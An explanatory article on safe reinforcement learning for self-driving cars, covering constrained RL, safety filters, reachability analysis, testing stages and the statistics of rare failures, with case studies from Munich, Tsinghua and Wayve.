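# Safe reinforcement learning in self-driving cars, drones and medical treatment: ten cases

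## What safe reinforcement learning is and how a safety claim is tested

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from numerical rewards for the results of its actions. It tries actions, or works through records of actions that people took, and shifts towards those that earned more reward, without being shown the correct action in each situation. Safe reinforcement learning is the subfield for tasks where a bad action can injure or kill, such as driving, flying among obstacles or setting the dose of a drug. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) defines the subfield's goal as maximising reward while satisfying safety constraints, both during training and after deployment. Training is a large part of the difficulty, because a program that learns by trial and error ordinarily has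 to crash before it learns to avoid crashing.

### Markov decision processes

Researchers model such tasks as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a reward for each action in each state, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state is assumed to depend only on the present state and action. The state must therefore include everything that affects what happens next. For example, a model of driving that leaves out whether the road is wet breaks this assumption.

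In a simple example, a car following a lorry is in one of three states: a safe gap, a short gap, or crashed. At each step it either holds its speed, for a reward of 1, or brakes, for a reward of 0. Holding speed at a safe gap keeps the gap safe nine times in ten and shortens it one time in ten. Holding speed at a short gap causes a crash one time in a hundred and otherwise leaves the gap short. Braking at a short gap makes it safe again. A crash ends the drive, so the car earns no further reward. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

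A policy is a rule that maps each state to an action, or to a probability for each action; in the systems that people build it is usually a neural network. The value of a state under a policy is the discounted reward that the policy can expect to collect from there on:

V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

For the policy "brake whenever the gap is short", V(safe) = 1 + 0.9 × (0.9 V(safe) + 0.1 V(short)) and V(short) = 0.9 V(safe), which gives V(safe) = 9.17. A similar calculation for the policy "never brake" gives 9.61, so a reinforcement learner that worked perfectly would learn never to brake. A crash counts against a policy only through the reward lost afterwards, and when the chance of a crash is one in a hundred, that loss is too small to make braking the better choice. The designer can subtract a penalty for each crash. In this example, the best policy switches from never braking at a short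 gap to always braking there once the penalty exceeds exactly 10.

The calculation used known probabilities, but a real learner has to estimate them, either by trial or from records. Learning by trial means acting, observing what follows and adjusting the policy. In the example, this produces an average of one crash per hundred steps at a short gap. Offline reinforcement learning uses only recorded decisions, so training endangers nobody. However, logs from careful drivers who always brake do not show what happens when a car holds its speed at a short gap, so the learner has to guess. A neural network's guess is sometimes far too optimistic. Medical researchers mostly work from records because they may not experiment on patients just to train a program. They then depend on off-policy evaluation, which uses data recorded under one policy to estimate how a new one would have performed.

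### Constrained reinforcement learning

Choosing a crash penalty by hand is awkward. A designer who guessed 8 in the lorry example would get a car that never brakes, and nothing in the training would give the mistake away. Constrained reinforcement learning takes the crash out of the reward and puts it into a separate cost c, with a limit d on its expected sum:

maximise J(π) = E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to C(π) = E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d

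π is the policy, and sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t. If a crash has a cost of 1, the never-braking policy has an expected cost of 0.043 from a safe gap, and the braking policy has an expected cost of 0. Suppose the designer sets d at 0.02.

The usual way to solve the problem is to bring the penalty back, under the name of a Lagrange multiplier λ, and to let the algorithm find its size. The Lagrangian is J(π) − λ(C(π) − d), and for a fixed λ its best policy is simply the best policy for the reward r − λc. The algorithm then alternates between policy and multiplier:

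1. Start with λ = 0 and train a policy on the reward r − λc. In the example this policy never brakes.
2. Measure its expected cost, which is 0.043.
3. Replace λ by λ + α(C(π) − d), where α is a step size, and never let it fall below zero. With α = 100, λ rises by about 2.35.
4. Train again with the new λ, and repeat.

After five rounds λ is 11.7, past the critical value of 10, and the car begins to brake. Its cost drops to 0, below the limit, so the next update lowers λ to 9.7 and the car tailgates again. λ then keeps moving above and below 10. The best policy under the limit is a mixture of braking and tailgating, for instance one that tailgates on 46% of drives, which brings the expected cost to exactly 0.02. Kushwaha and colleagues credit Eitan Altman's 1999 work with the general result that an optimal policy under constraints exists for finite problems and may have to be random.

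Training passes through policies that break the safety limit, because the multiplier rises only after the cost has been too high. The limit also permits some danger, and the best policy will take all that is permitted whenever doing so increases its reward.

An average also hides how the harm is spread. Suppose the limit is 0.1 units of damage per trip. One car scrapes a kerb on every tenth trip, causing 1 unit of damage each time. Another drives perfectly on 99,999 trips out of 100,000 but hits a pedestrian on the remaining one, which counts as 10,000 units. Both average 0.1, so both meet the limit. Discounting can hide even more. The car that never brakes behind its lorry is certain to crash eventually, yet its discounted damage is only 0.043, because a crash 22 steps ahead counts less than a tenth as much as a crash now.

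Kushwaha and colleagues describe several stricter limits that researchers can choose from. One limits the probability of failure, but even with a cap of one disaster per million trips, a fleet that makes a million trips a day could still have about one disaster a day. Another limits conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average cost over only the worst outcomes. Over the worst 1% of trips, the kerb-scraping car has an average cost of 1 and the other car an average of 10, so CVaR distinguishes between them. The strictest limit must hold at every step, such as a minimum distance for a car, an altitude corridor for a drone or a maximum dose for a patient. Learning algorithms are bad at meeting this kind of limit on their own, so engineers usually enforce it from outside the algorithm.

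### Four kinds of guarantee

When a paper calls a learned policy safe, the claim may be any of four quite different things.

Constrained reinforcement learning aims to keep the expected cost within a limit, d. A policy can meet this limit and still cause rare disasters. The limit is also guaranteed only for the exact solution of the mathematical problem, which a neural network trained on finite data approximates. When a paper reports that the constraint was satisfied, this usually means that the average cost measured in simulation was below d.

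To get a statistical bound, testers run a finished policy many times, count the failures and compute an upper limit on the failure rate at a stated confidence, usually 95%. They do not need to understand how the policy works, so the method suits neural networks. The bound applies only to the conditions sampled in the tests. For example, a bound from tests on dry summer roads does not cover winter driving.

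Other claims are relative, meaning that the new policy must perform no worse than a baseline, such as the existing controller, human drivers or doctors' usual practice. Developers release it only if a cautious estimate of its performance at least matches the baseline's. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, mentions a looser version from drug trials, the non-inferiority test, which would allow a driverless car to be worse than people by no more than a small margin. Such a guarantee is only as good as its baseline, and the choice of baseline is open to dispute. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, compares its crash rate with that of all human drivers in the same areas, including drunk and distracted ones, because, it says, no one knows how many miles sober and attentive people drive. The human baseline also changes over time. *Driving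 to Safety* gives the US rate as 1.73 road deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 and 1.09 in 2013. The federal road-safety agency, NHTSA, estimates 1.19 for 2024 and 1.10 for 2025 in its *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026).

The remaining kind is a worst-case proof under a model, which is a mathematical argument that no sequence of events allowed by the model ends in a failure. It covers every case inside the model, including those no tester would have thought of, and in its pure form it doesn't involve probability. It doesn't prove that the world behaves like the model.

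### Safety filters

Nobody can yet write such a proof for a large neural network that drives a car. Engineers instead prove something about a much simpler component, called a safety filter or shield. The filter checks each action that the policy proposes before the machine carries it out, and replaces any that would be unsafe. The policy can be opaque, because the proof concerns only the filter and its fallback action.

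Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, explain the principle with a train that must stop before a point e on the track. The train is at position x with speed v. A learned driver may accelerate at rate A or brake at rate B, and its next decision comes at most T seconds later. The filter lets it accelerate only if

x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ e

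The terms vT + AT²/2 are the distance the train covers while it accelerates, and the last term is the distance it then needs to stop. If the sum exceeds e, the filter brakes instead. In the proof, a state is safe if full braking from there would stop the train in time, that is, if x + v²/(2B) ≤ e. The train starts in a safe state, braking keeps it in one, and the filter allows acceleration only if the train will still be in one at the next decision. The train therefore always stays in a safe state, whatever the learned driver does.

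At 20 metres per second, with A = 0.5, B = 1 and T = 1, the filter requires 230.4 metres of free track before it allows acceleration. If the rails are wet and the brakes deliver 0.8 instead of 1, a train that accelerated with exactly 230.4 metres left will overrun the stopping point by about 52 metres. The proof is correct, but it assumes B = 1, which was false on the wet rails.

Assuming the worst possible brakes is cautious, but it makes the train run very slowly. Feng and colleagues propose a filter that starts with pessimistic bounds on the unknown quantities and loosens its restrictions as measurements come in during the journey. Because the measurements are noisy, the worst-case proof relies on a statistical bound, so the guarantee is probabilistic.

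A train on a track is an easy case because it moves in one dimension and its stopping point is fixed. For cars and drones, engineers compute the safe set by reachability analysis, which works out every state that a vehicle or another road user could reach within a given time. They may also keep the vehicle inside the safe set with a control barrier function, which limits how fast it may approach the edge. The model must also account for other people. If it allows a neighbouring driver to do anything physically possible, a car can often be safe only when parked. Designers therefore assume that the neighbouring driver will show some restraint, and the safety proof no longer applies if that assumption is wrong.

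### Stages of testing

Every guarantee depends on assumptions, so developers test, usually starting in simulation. Simulation costs little, a simulated crash harms nobody, and testers can stage a rare event a million times. But a policy may perform differently in the world than in simulation, a problem called the simulation-to-reality gap. Real sensors are noisy and real brakes respond late, while simulated pedestrians tend to be too orderly and simulated patients respond to drugs as an equation prescribes. Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse because the learner will find flaws in the simulator that yield reward, and a policy that relies on those flaws fails outside it. Even a good simulation tests only what its designers chose to test. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put its own software into them. The software avoided every crash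 when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. These results are good evidence about crashes that people cause, but they provide almost no evidence about crashes that only a machine would cause.

Recorded data come from real sensors and real people. The common method in driving is log replay, in which the policy drives through recorded traffic while the other road users repeat what they did. If the tested car brakes earlier than the original driver did, the car behind still moves as recorded and may pass through it. Medical records are limited in a similar way, because they contain each patient's outcome only under the treatment given.

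Closed-site tests include the real hardware, with its delays, tyre friction and sensor faults, and use dummies or staged traffic to create dangerous situations. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source system designed to drive without a human under set conditions, both in simulation and on the University of Michigan's test track. The system showed 6 of the 14 driving skills assessed and crashed 3.01 times per thousand miles, which the paper estimates is about 1,000 times the human rate. The tests also revealed previously unknown unsafe situations. Tests at this stage are good at showing that a system is unsafe. A pass would have been weaker evidence of safety, because the assessment covers only 14 skills and a track offers only a few hours of staged events.

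In silent-mode evaluation, the system runs in a working car or hospital ward, but its outputs are hidden from the people making the decisions. Researchers learn whether it copes with live data, which arrive late and with gaps, and how often it disagrees with the driver or doctor. Because no one acts on its advice, they cannot tell whether that advice would have helped.

In supervised use, the policy acts while a person stands ready to overrule it, such as a safety operator behind the wheel or a doctor who approves each dose. The consequences are real, but the supervisor prevents some of the failures that the test should count. Kalra and Paddock describe how developers of driverless cars examine each takeover afterwards to judge whether a crash would have followed, which is itself a small simulation. The results also reflect the person and the policy together, so they do not apply to the policy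 acting alone.

A randomised trial chooses at random which patients, or which trips, get the policy. The two groups then differ in everything else only by chance, so a difference in outcomes larger than chance would produce must come from the policy. Randomised trials are standard for new drugs but rare in driving, where developers adjust for differences by calculation instead. Waymo reweights the human crash rate to match the parts of each city where its cars drive, and corrects for injuries that people never reported to the police. It does not correct for the time of day, which affects crash rates, because the mileage data are annual averages. Randomisation would have balanced the time of day without anyone measuring it. However, a trial measures only the average effect among the people who took part, and few trials are large enough to detect a harm that affects one patient in several thousand.

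### The rule of three

Rare failures are a problem at every stage, and a simple calculation shows how large the problem is. Suppose a policy fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without any failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If n trials have in fact passed without failure, the values of p that remain plausible are those for which this result was not too surprising. At 95% confidence the largest such p solves

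(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is nearly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

A drone that has made 100 flights without a crash has therefore shown a crash rate below about 3% per flight. A drone that crashes once in 34 flights on average would still produce that record about one time in twenty. Lowering the bound to one in a thousand takes 3,000 flights without a crash or, for a drug-dosing policy, 3,000 patients without the harm being tested for. The bound assumes that the flights are independent, but a hundred flights over one course in still air are closer to one trial repeated than to a hundred samples of the conditions a drone will meet. It also assumes that the crash rate stays the same, so if developers retrain the policy after flight 100, the new policy strictly has no test flights.

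Kalra and Paddock applied the same formula to driving, with each mile as a trial. Human drivers have a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so p is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, and the cars would have to drive 3/p, or about 275 million miles, without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver, close to the 275 million required. This does not show that they have matched the human fatality rate, because the 275 million figure assumes no deaths, and people can die in crashes that the self-driving car did not cause. In August 2026, a car in Dallas struck a man, who was thrown against a Waymo in the opposite lane and died, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Waymo's method counts crashes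 regardless of fault, so it would probably include a death like this. A single death raises the 3 in the rule to about 4.7 and the required distance to about 435 million miles. Waymo says it has too few miles for a significant comparison of fatalities and does not report them as a separate category.

Stronger claims require even more driving. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles to show with 95% confidence that its fatality rate is 20% lower than that of human drivers, with an 80% chance that the test detects the difference. For a 5% improvement, the fleet would have to drive 215 billion miles.

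Safety claims about more common harms take fewer miles to test. At the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, 3.9 million injury-free miles are enough for the basic bound, and the road evidence on injuries is now substantial. Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death. Waymo did the analysis itself and pooled many versions of the software. But the analysis uses crash reports that federal rules require the company to file, and outsiders can download the data and repeat the calculation.

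## Lane changes and emergency steering with computed safe sets

Researchers at the Technical University of Munich have built driving policies that can choose only among manoeuvres that a safety filter has just verified. The filter computes every position that nearby vehicles could legally reach in the next few seconds and discards any manoeuvre that could lead into one of them. It also keeps a verified fallback ready in case no other manoeuvre passes. *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, 2024) collects several of these systems, including a 2020 system for motorway lane changes and a 2022 system for city junctions. The systems guarantee that the car never causes a collision, even in the worst case, provided that traffic behaves as the model allows.

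### Checking a manoeuvre

The 2020 policy has four possible actions: change to the left lane, change to the right lane, continue in the same lane, or hand over to a cruise control that provably keeps a safe distance. The cruise control serves only as the fallback. For the other three actions, the filter works as follows:

1. It predicts where each surrounding vehicle could be at every moment of the next few seconds, using reachability analysis. For example, a car moving at 20 metres per second that can brake or accelerate at up to 11.5 m/s² will be between 17 and 63 metres further along the road after two seconds. Traffic rules narrow the prediction, since vehicles may not reverse on a motorway.
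2. It turns the action into an exact path for its own car, up to 2.7 seconds long, and adds full braking at the end.
3. It rejects the action if the car could overlap another vehicle's predicted positions at any moment on that path.
4. It also rejects the action if the path ends outside the invariably safe set, which contains the states from which the car can avoid causing a collision indefinitely.

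Without the last check, the filter could approve a path that avoids collisions for 2.7 seconds but ends with the car at full speed just behind a stationary lorry.

The main test for the invariably safe set is the distance to the vehicle in front. If the car drives at speed v_f behind a vehicle at speed v_l, both can brake at a, and the car takes time t to react, it needs a gap of at least

d = (v_f² − v_l²)/(2a) + v_f t

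The 2020 system uses a = 11.5 m/s² and t = 0.32 seconds. Suppose the car drives at 30 metres per second and the vehicle in front at 20. The required gap is 500/23 + 30 × 0.32, or 31.3 metres. If the vehicle in front brakes fully, it stops after 17.4 metres. The car covers 9.6 metres before its brakes act and another 39.1 metres while braking, 48.7 metres in all. With a gap of 35 metres it stops 3.7 metres short of the other vehicle, but with 25 metres it crashes, so the filter rejects any action that would leave a gap of 25 metres at these speeds. The same formula applies to traffic approaching from behind during a lane change. A car at 20 metres per second may pull out in front of one at 30 only if the gap is at least 31.3 metres.

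### Safety during training

At the start of training, the policy is a neural network with random weights, so it chooses actions more or less at random. The filter makes this harmless because its proof holds for an untrained policy as well as a trained one. In the 2020 system, the learning algorithm adds random noise to the network's score for each action and takes the action with the highest total. The filter sets the score of every unsafe action to minus infinity, so the policy explores only among actions that have passed the check.

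Wang and Althoff, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Automated Vehicles via Online Reachability Analysis*, extend the idea to policies that control acceleration and steering directly. Their policy proposes a series of control inputs for the next two seconds. The filter accepts the series if it obeys the vehicle's dynamics, avoids all predicted positions and ends in the invariably safe set. Otherwise, the filter replaces it with the closest series that meets these conditions. Engineers call this design a predictive safety filter because it checks the planned future as well as the present state. In training on recorded motorway traffic, a policy without the filter crashed or left the road almost every time during the first third. The filtered policy never caused a collision or left the road, and it learned faster.

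A policy trained with a filter comes to depend on it. When Krasowski and her co-authors switched off the filter in the 2020 system, the policies trained with it collided in 23% and 27% of the test scenarios, depending on the type of network, while policies trained without it collided in about 1%. The policies trained with the filter had never encountered dangerous situations or been penalized for them, so they had not learned to avoid them.

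Policies trained without the filter reached their goal in 87% of tests and caused no collisions when the filter was added after training. A developer who trains in simulation, where crashes do no harm, could therefore leave the filter out until deployment. Training with the filter took a third as many steps, but each step took 5.46 seconds instead of 0.112, so training needed about 16 times as much computation overall.

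### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes a limit on how hard other vehicles can brake or accelerate. A lorry that hits a bridge pier exceeds this limit because it stops almost at once. In the example above, the following distance of 31.3 metres assumes that the vehicle in front travels another 17.4 metres before it stops. If that vehicle stops instantly, the car runs into it at 20 metres per second.

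The guarantee also depends on other drivers obeying the traffic rules, which is why Wang and Althoff call it "legal safety". Their filter assumes, for instance, that vehicles use only the lanes open to them and that certain vehicles keep a safe distance from the car. When the filter detects a violation, it drops the broken assumption and predicts that the offending vehicle could occupy a larger area. If no path then passes the check, the car continues on its last verified plan. If it reaches the end of that plan without finding a new one, it brakes or accelerates as hard as it can. It may still crash, but the guarantee covers only collisions that the car itself causes.

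The filter also depends on correct perception. Wang and Althoff allow for errors of 0.1 metres in the car's own starting position and 0.1 metres per second in its speed. But if the sensors miss a vehicle, the filter has no predicted positions for it and can approve a path straight into it. The Munich tests on recorded traffic did not examine this danger, because the motorway data come from drones filming from above and the junction tests gave the policy exact positions with nothing hidden from view.

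The model of the car must also match the real car, especially its brakes and tyres. On a slippery surface with a friction coefficient of 0.3, no car can brake harder than about 2.9 m/s². The required gap in the example then grows from 31 metres to about 95, and a filter still set to 11.5 m/s² would allow a gap that is far too short. Engineers can check that the model covers everything the real vehicle does by comparing it with recordings of the vehicle.

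Finally, the proof assumes the computation takes no time. Wang and Althoff's filter took 473 milliseconds on average on a server processor, but the car was supposed to make a new plan every 400 milliseconds, so that implementation was too slow for a real car. Wang and Althoff expect to speed it up by removing the parts written in Python, a slow programming language. If the filter finishes late, the car can still follow its previous plan to a safe state, so in principle the delay affects progress more than safety.

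### Tests on recorded traffic and a model car

For the 2020 tests, the Munich group used drone recordings of German motorways. They removed one car from each recording, and the policy had to drive from that car's first position to its last, usually within about 12.5 seconds. The 2022 tests used the same method at three junctions in Aachen, with pedestrians and cyclists removed. In both sets of tests, the recorded cars follow their logged paths and don't react to the tested car, so they can hit it from behind. The researchers did not count such collisions. The table gives the results Krasowski reports for scenarios not used in training.

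| Test | Goal reached, no filter | Collisions caused, no filter | Goal reached, with filter | Collisions caused, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway, network with memory | 95.0% | 1.3% | 87.5% | 0% |
| Motorway, network without memory | 97.1% | 0.8% | 75.4% | 0% |
| Bendplatz junction | 65.9% | 4.1% | 29.9% | 0% |
| Frankenburg junction | 44.4% | 7.2% | 25.3% | 0% |
| Heckstraße junction | 75.0% | 1.4% | 28.8% | 0% |

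On the motorway, the filter moderately reduced progress. The filtered policies drove at nearly the same average speeds as the human drivers they replaced and always kept the safe distance, which the human drivers sometimes failed to do.

At the junctions, the filtered car failed to reach its goal in about seven of every ten attempts. The filter ignored right of way and let the car enter a junction only if no other vehicle could occupy its path there, whereas a human driver on a priority road relies on others to give way. Krasowski and her co-authors tested the lane check and the junction check separately. With the lane check alone, the policy reached its goal more often and crashed less often than the unfiltered one at Bendplatz and Frankenburg, but did slightly worse on both measures at Heckstraße. Collisions fell to zero only when both checks were used. The junction check therefore caused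 most of the lost progress, and Krasowski proposes adding right-of-way rules to it. This would let the car move more freely, but its safety would then depend on other drivers giving way.

The zeros in the table are weak evidence without the proof. The junction tests covered about 1,450 scenarios, so by the rule of three they show only that the filtered car causes a collision in fewer than about 0.2% of such scenarios. A car that caused a collision at one in every thousand junctions would be intolerable on the road, but it could still have passed these tests.

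The tests also left out difficult starting positions. Wang and Althoff's filter could find no verified plan from the starting position in 17.6% of the 2,816 recorded scenarios. Before training, they removed the scenarios in which the filter could find no safe way to control the car's speed (16.5% of the total), leaving 2,352. Some of the removed positions may have been safe, because the filter saves time by simplifying the safe set, which leaves out part of it. But human drivers had been in all of them, so a car that switched on its filter in ordinary traffic would sometimes start without any guarantee of safety.

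Tests on hardware have been much more limited. Krasowski reports that a related filter ran fast enough to steer an F1TENTH, a one-tenth-scale model racing car, around stationary obstacles. She says that larger systems need more thorough testing, and suggests using the university's full-size research car, EDGAR, for future tests.

### Learning the safe set from test drives

The Munich filter is designed to keep a car out of emergencies. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses emergencies in which an obstacle suddenly appears on a slippery road and it may already be too late to avoid a collision by braking. In the paper's scenario, the centre of a stationary obstacle 5 metres long lies 40 metres along a straight road with a friction coefficient of 0.3. Full braking from 15 metres per second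 takes about 38 metres, which is too far given the lengths of the car and the obstacle. The policy has to steer around the obstacle and bring the car back to its lane without skidding, while a separate controller tries to hold the speed.

The team at Tsinghua University in Beijing starts with a function h(x) that scores how dangerous a state x is at that moment. It combines the distance to the obstacle with a measure of how close the car is to skidding, and it is negative when the car is safe on both counts. A car heading for the obstacle at high speed can have a negative score until just before the crash, so h alone gives too little warning. A threshold on time to collision, which the section on Interstate 24 covers, gives earlier warning but does not account for skidding.

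Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a mathematical method for computing safe sets, replaces h(x) with a value V(x). V(x) is the worst score the car will get from state x onwards if it steers as well as possible against the worst possible disturbances, such as bumps in the road. The safe set consists of all states with V(x) ≤ 0. The standard method computes V at every point of a grid over the state variables. The Tsinghua model has six variables, including speed, rate of turn and position relative to the obstacle, so a grid with 100 points per variable would have a trillion points.

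Jiang and colleagues therefore train a neural network to estimate V. Five professional drivers made more than 300 avoidance runs in a Changan Deepal SL03, a production passenger car. The researchers expanded the recordings to about 4.4 million samples by mirroring and shifting them. Each sample contains a state x, the driver's action and the next state x′, and the network learns the value of that action from the target

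0.01 h(x) + 0.99 max{h(x), V(x′)}

Because of the maximum, a state's target reflects danger that comes later. Suppose a state looks safe, with h = −2, but leads to one with V = 0.5, from which the car can no longer stay safe. The first state's target is then −0.02 + 0.495 = 0.475, which marks it as unsafe too. A second network estimates V(x) itself, giving more weight to the safer actions in the data because V assumes good steering.

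The learned set then defines the cost in constrained reinforcement learning, which is zero inside the set and increases outside it. The Lagrange multiplier responds to the current excess cost, its accumulated total and its trend, which reduces the swings that a simpler update produces. In simulations with ten random seeds per version, neither this method nor two simplified versions hit the obstacle. The full method also returned to its lane and reached the target point every time. A version that used h in place of V did so in 70% of runs, so looking ahead helped with the recovery after the swerve.

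The team then tested the policy in the Changan on a slippery site, at about 15 metres per second and with electronic stability control disabled. Stability control normally brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, so without it the policy had to keep the car stable by itself. For comparison, the team also tested the same car with a conventional controller that plans a path and tracks it. The table shows the peak values Jiang and colleagues report. The first three rows are scores without stated units, and a more negative score means a larger margin.

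| Measure | Learned policy | Conventional controller |
|---|---|---|
| Learned safety value V | −0.031 | −0.022 |
| Obstacle score | −1.148 | −1.039 |
| Stability score | −3.966 | −2.563 |
| Sideways speed | 0.67 m/s | 1.24 m/s |
| Rate of turn | 15.5°/s | 32.1°/s |
| Steering angle | 4.96° | 11.25° |

Both controllers avoided the obstacle and stayed inside the learned safe set, but the policy did so with about half the sideways speed and less than half the steering. These direct measurements are better evidence than the difference in V, because only the policy was trained to keep V low. The paper shows one run for each controller and does not give the total number of runs. A single success is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 95%. The test therefore shows that the policy can work on a real car, but not how reliably.

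A learned safe set gives a weaker guarantee than a computed one. The Munich filter predicts an area that provably contains every movement its model allows, so its approximations err towards caution, whereas a neural network can err in either direction. If the network estimates V at −0.02 where the true value is 0.02, it labels a dangerous state safe, and Jiang and colleagues give no bound on such errors. They prove that repeatedly calculating V exactly would converge, but the proof does not cover a network fitted to a limited set of drives. The training target also uses the next state the car reached, while the theory requires the worst state that any disturbance could have produced, so a patch of ice that none of the drivers met has no effect on the learned set.

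The Munich filter checks every manoeuvre before the car carries it out, whereas the Tsinghua policy uses its safe set only as a training cost with a limit on the average. The Tsinghua paper describes no filter that would stop a bad steering command on the road, so even a perfect safe set would not guarantee that the policy stays inside it. The learned set does have one practical advantage: it comes from a real car sliding on real tyres, where the simple vehicle models behind computed sets are least accurate. So far it covers one stationary obstacle on a straight road, and Jiang and colleagues leave moving obstacles, other traffic and changing grip to future work.

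## Cars that learn on the road and fall back on a trusted driver

A car can learn in traffic without a computed safe set if a trusted driver, either a person or a conventional driving program, takes over whenever the learned policy is likely to do badly. Researchers who use this design usually promise that the car will drive no worse than its trusted driver. That promise depends on how good the driver is and how reliably the system switches when it should.

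### Wayve's experiment in 2018

*Learning to Drive in a Day* (Kendall, Hawke and colleagues, 2018) describes how the British company Wayve taught a small electric car, a Renault Twizy, to stay in its lane on a 250-metre stretch of private road. The policy was a neural network that started with random weights. Its inputs were the image from a single camera, the car's speed and the steering angle, and its outputs were a new steering angle and a target speed. The reward was forward speed, and an episode ended when the safety driver took control, so the total reward grew with the distance driven before an intervention. After each episode, the on-board computer updated the network for about 25 seconds while the driver moved the car back to the middle of the lane.

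The first version learned from raw images. After 35 episodes and 37 minutes of training, it drove 143 metres per intervention, compared with 23 metres for a car that went straight ahead. In the second version, another network first compressed each image into a short list of numbers. This version drove the whole road without an intervention after 11 episodes and 15 minutes of training.

The only protections were the safety driver and an automatic cut-off at 10 km/h. The learning algorithm added random noise to its commands to discover what worked. The team had to tune this noise with the driver in mind, because large swings let the algorithm explore more situations but are harder for a person to anticipate.

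One run of 250 metres without an intervention is very little evidence, because by the rule of three it is compatible with an average of one intervention every 83 metres. Wayve nevertheless hoped to extend the method to whole fleets. Osborne Clarke's *Is there a better way for autonomous cars to learn to drive?* quotes the company's suggestion that such a fleet might become "super-human" after a few months of feedback from safety drivers.

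Kendall and colleagues noted that as the car improves, interventions become rarer and the policy has less to learn from. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DRARL*, cite an average of one intervention per 47,000 km for self-driving cars in the United States. They also found that training directly on recorded interventions does not reliably improve a policy. The mistake may have happened well before the driver reacted, a single event is too little to train on, and some drivers take over for no particular reason.

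Zhou and his co-authors worked with 2,843 interventions in robotaxis in Beijing and Guangzhou. Their program checks whether another road user did something that did not occur in the policy's training, such as a cyclist rushing across a junction. If so, it rebuilds the event in a simulator with many variations and trains the policy on them. It discards all other interventions as casual. This removes useless data, but it would also discard a case in which the policy made a mistake in ordinary traffic.

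### Choosing between two policies

In *Continuous improvement of self-driving cars using dynamic confidence-aware reinforcement learning*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023) at Tsinghua University present DCARL, a system that learns from data collected while driving and uses a default self-driving policy, rather than a human driver, as its baseline. They claim "guaranteed continuous improvement", meaning that more training never makes the car perform worse.

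The group developed the switching rule over several papers. In *Confidence-aware reinforcement learning for self-driving cars* (2021), Cao, Xu and colleagues let the learned policy act only when the rule-based baseline seems to be performing poorly and confidence in the learned policy is high. They measure confidence with the central limit theorem. If n independent drives have returns with standard deviation s, their average has a standard error of s/√n, and the range within 1.96 standard errors of the average is about a 95% confidence interval for the true value. Four times as many drives halve the width of that interval.

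Suppose a car is waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic. The baseline waits for a long gap, and the learned policy would take a shorter one.

| Policy | Recorded turns | Average return | Standard deviation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 400 | 10 | 5 | 9.5 to 10.5 |
| Learned, early | 25 | 12 | 10 | 8.1 to 15.9 |
| Learned, later | 400 | 12 | 10 | 11.0 to 13.0 |

Early on, the learned policy has the higher average, but its true value could easily be below the baseline's, so the car uses the baseline for the turn. After 400 turns, the learned policy's whole interval lies above the baseline's, and the car switches to the learned policy.

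In real traffic no two situations are identical, so a program cannot simply count earlier turns. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Identify, Estimate and Bound the Uncertainty of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, solve this with a group of neural networks:

1. They draw several new datasets from the recorded drives at random. Each is as large as the original, but some drives appear twice or more and others, about 37%, are missing. Statisticians call this the bootstrap.
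2. They train one value network on each dataset, starting from different random weights.
3. In each new situation, every network estimates the value of the learned policy's action and of the baseline's action.
4. The car takes the learned action only if its average estimate is at least as high as the baseline's and the share of networks that prefer it exceeds a threshold. A further condition keeps the learned policy inactive where there are almost no training data.

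If the threshold is 0.9 and only 7 of 10 networks rate the learned action higher than the baseline's, the baseline controls the car. The networks tend to disagree where data are scarce, because each was trained on different drives and its estimates still depend on its random starting weights.

In a simulated left turn across traffic, this system did better than its baseline even when the learned policy was poorly trained, and it improved with more data. The 2021 version outperformed both the baseline and the learned policy alone in a simulated two-lane roundabout. Cao and colleagues tested DCARL in simulation and on an experimental vehicle, and report that it matched or outperformed the default policy at every stage of training. They also demonstrated it on the vehicle at the 2022 Winter Olympics in Beijing.

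### What "guaranteed" means

A guarantee of continuous improvement would be especially valuable for a car that keeps learning. If each update were certain to be no worse than the version before it, the miles driven by earlier versions would still count as evidence for the new one.

Zhou and colleagues state their goal as a condition that holds in every situation, but the switching rule is weaker because it uses a probability threshold that the designer sets by hand. That probability concerns expected reward, so a policy that saves enough time can count as an improvement even if it crashes slightly more often.

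Repeated updates also raise the chance of accepting a worse policy at some point. In *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024), a new policy replaces the current one only if a cautious lower estimate of its performance exceeds the current policy's estimated performance. If this test had a 5% chance of accepting a worse policy, and developers independently tested 20 such policies, the chance of accepting at least one would be 64%.

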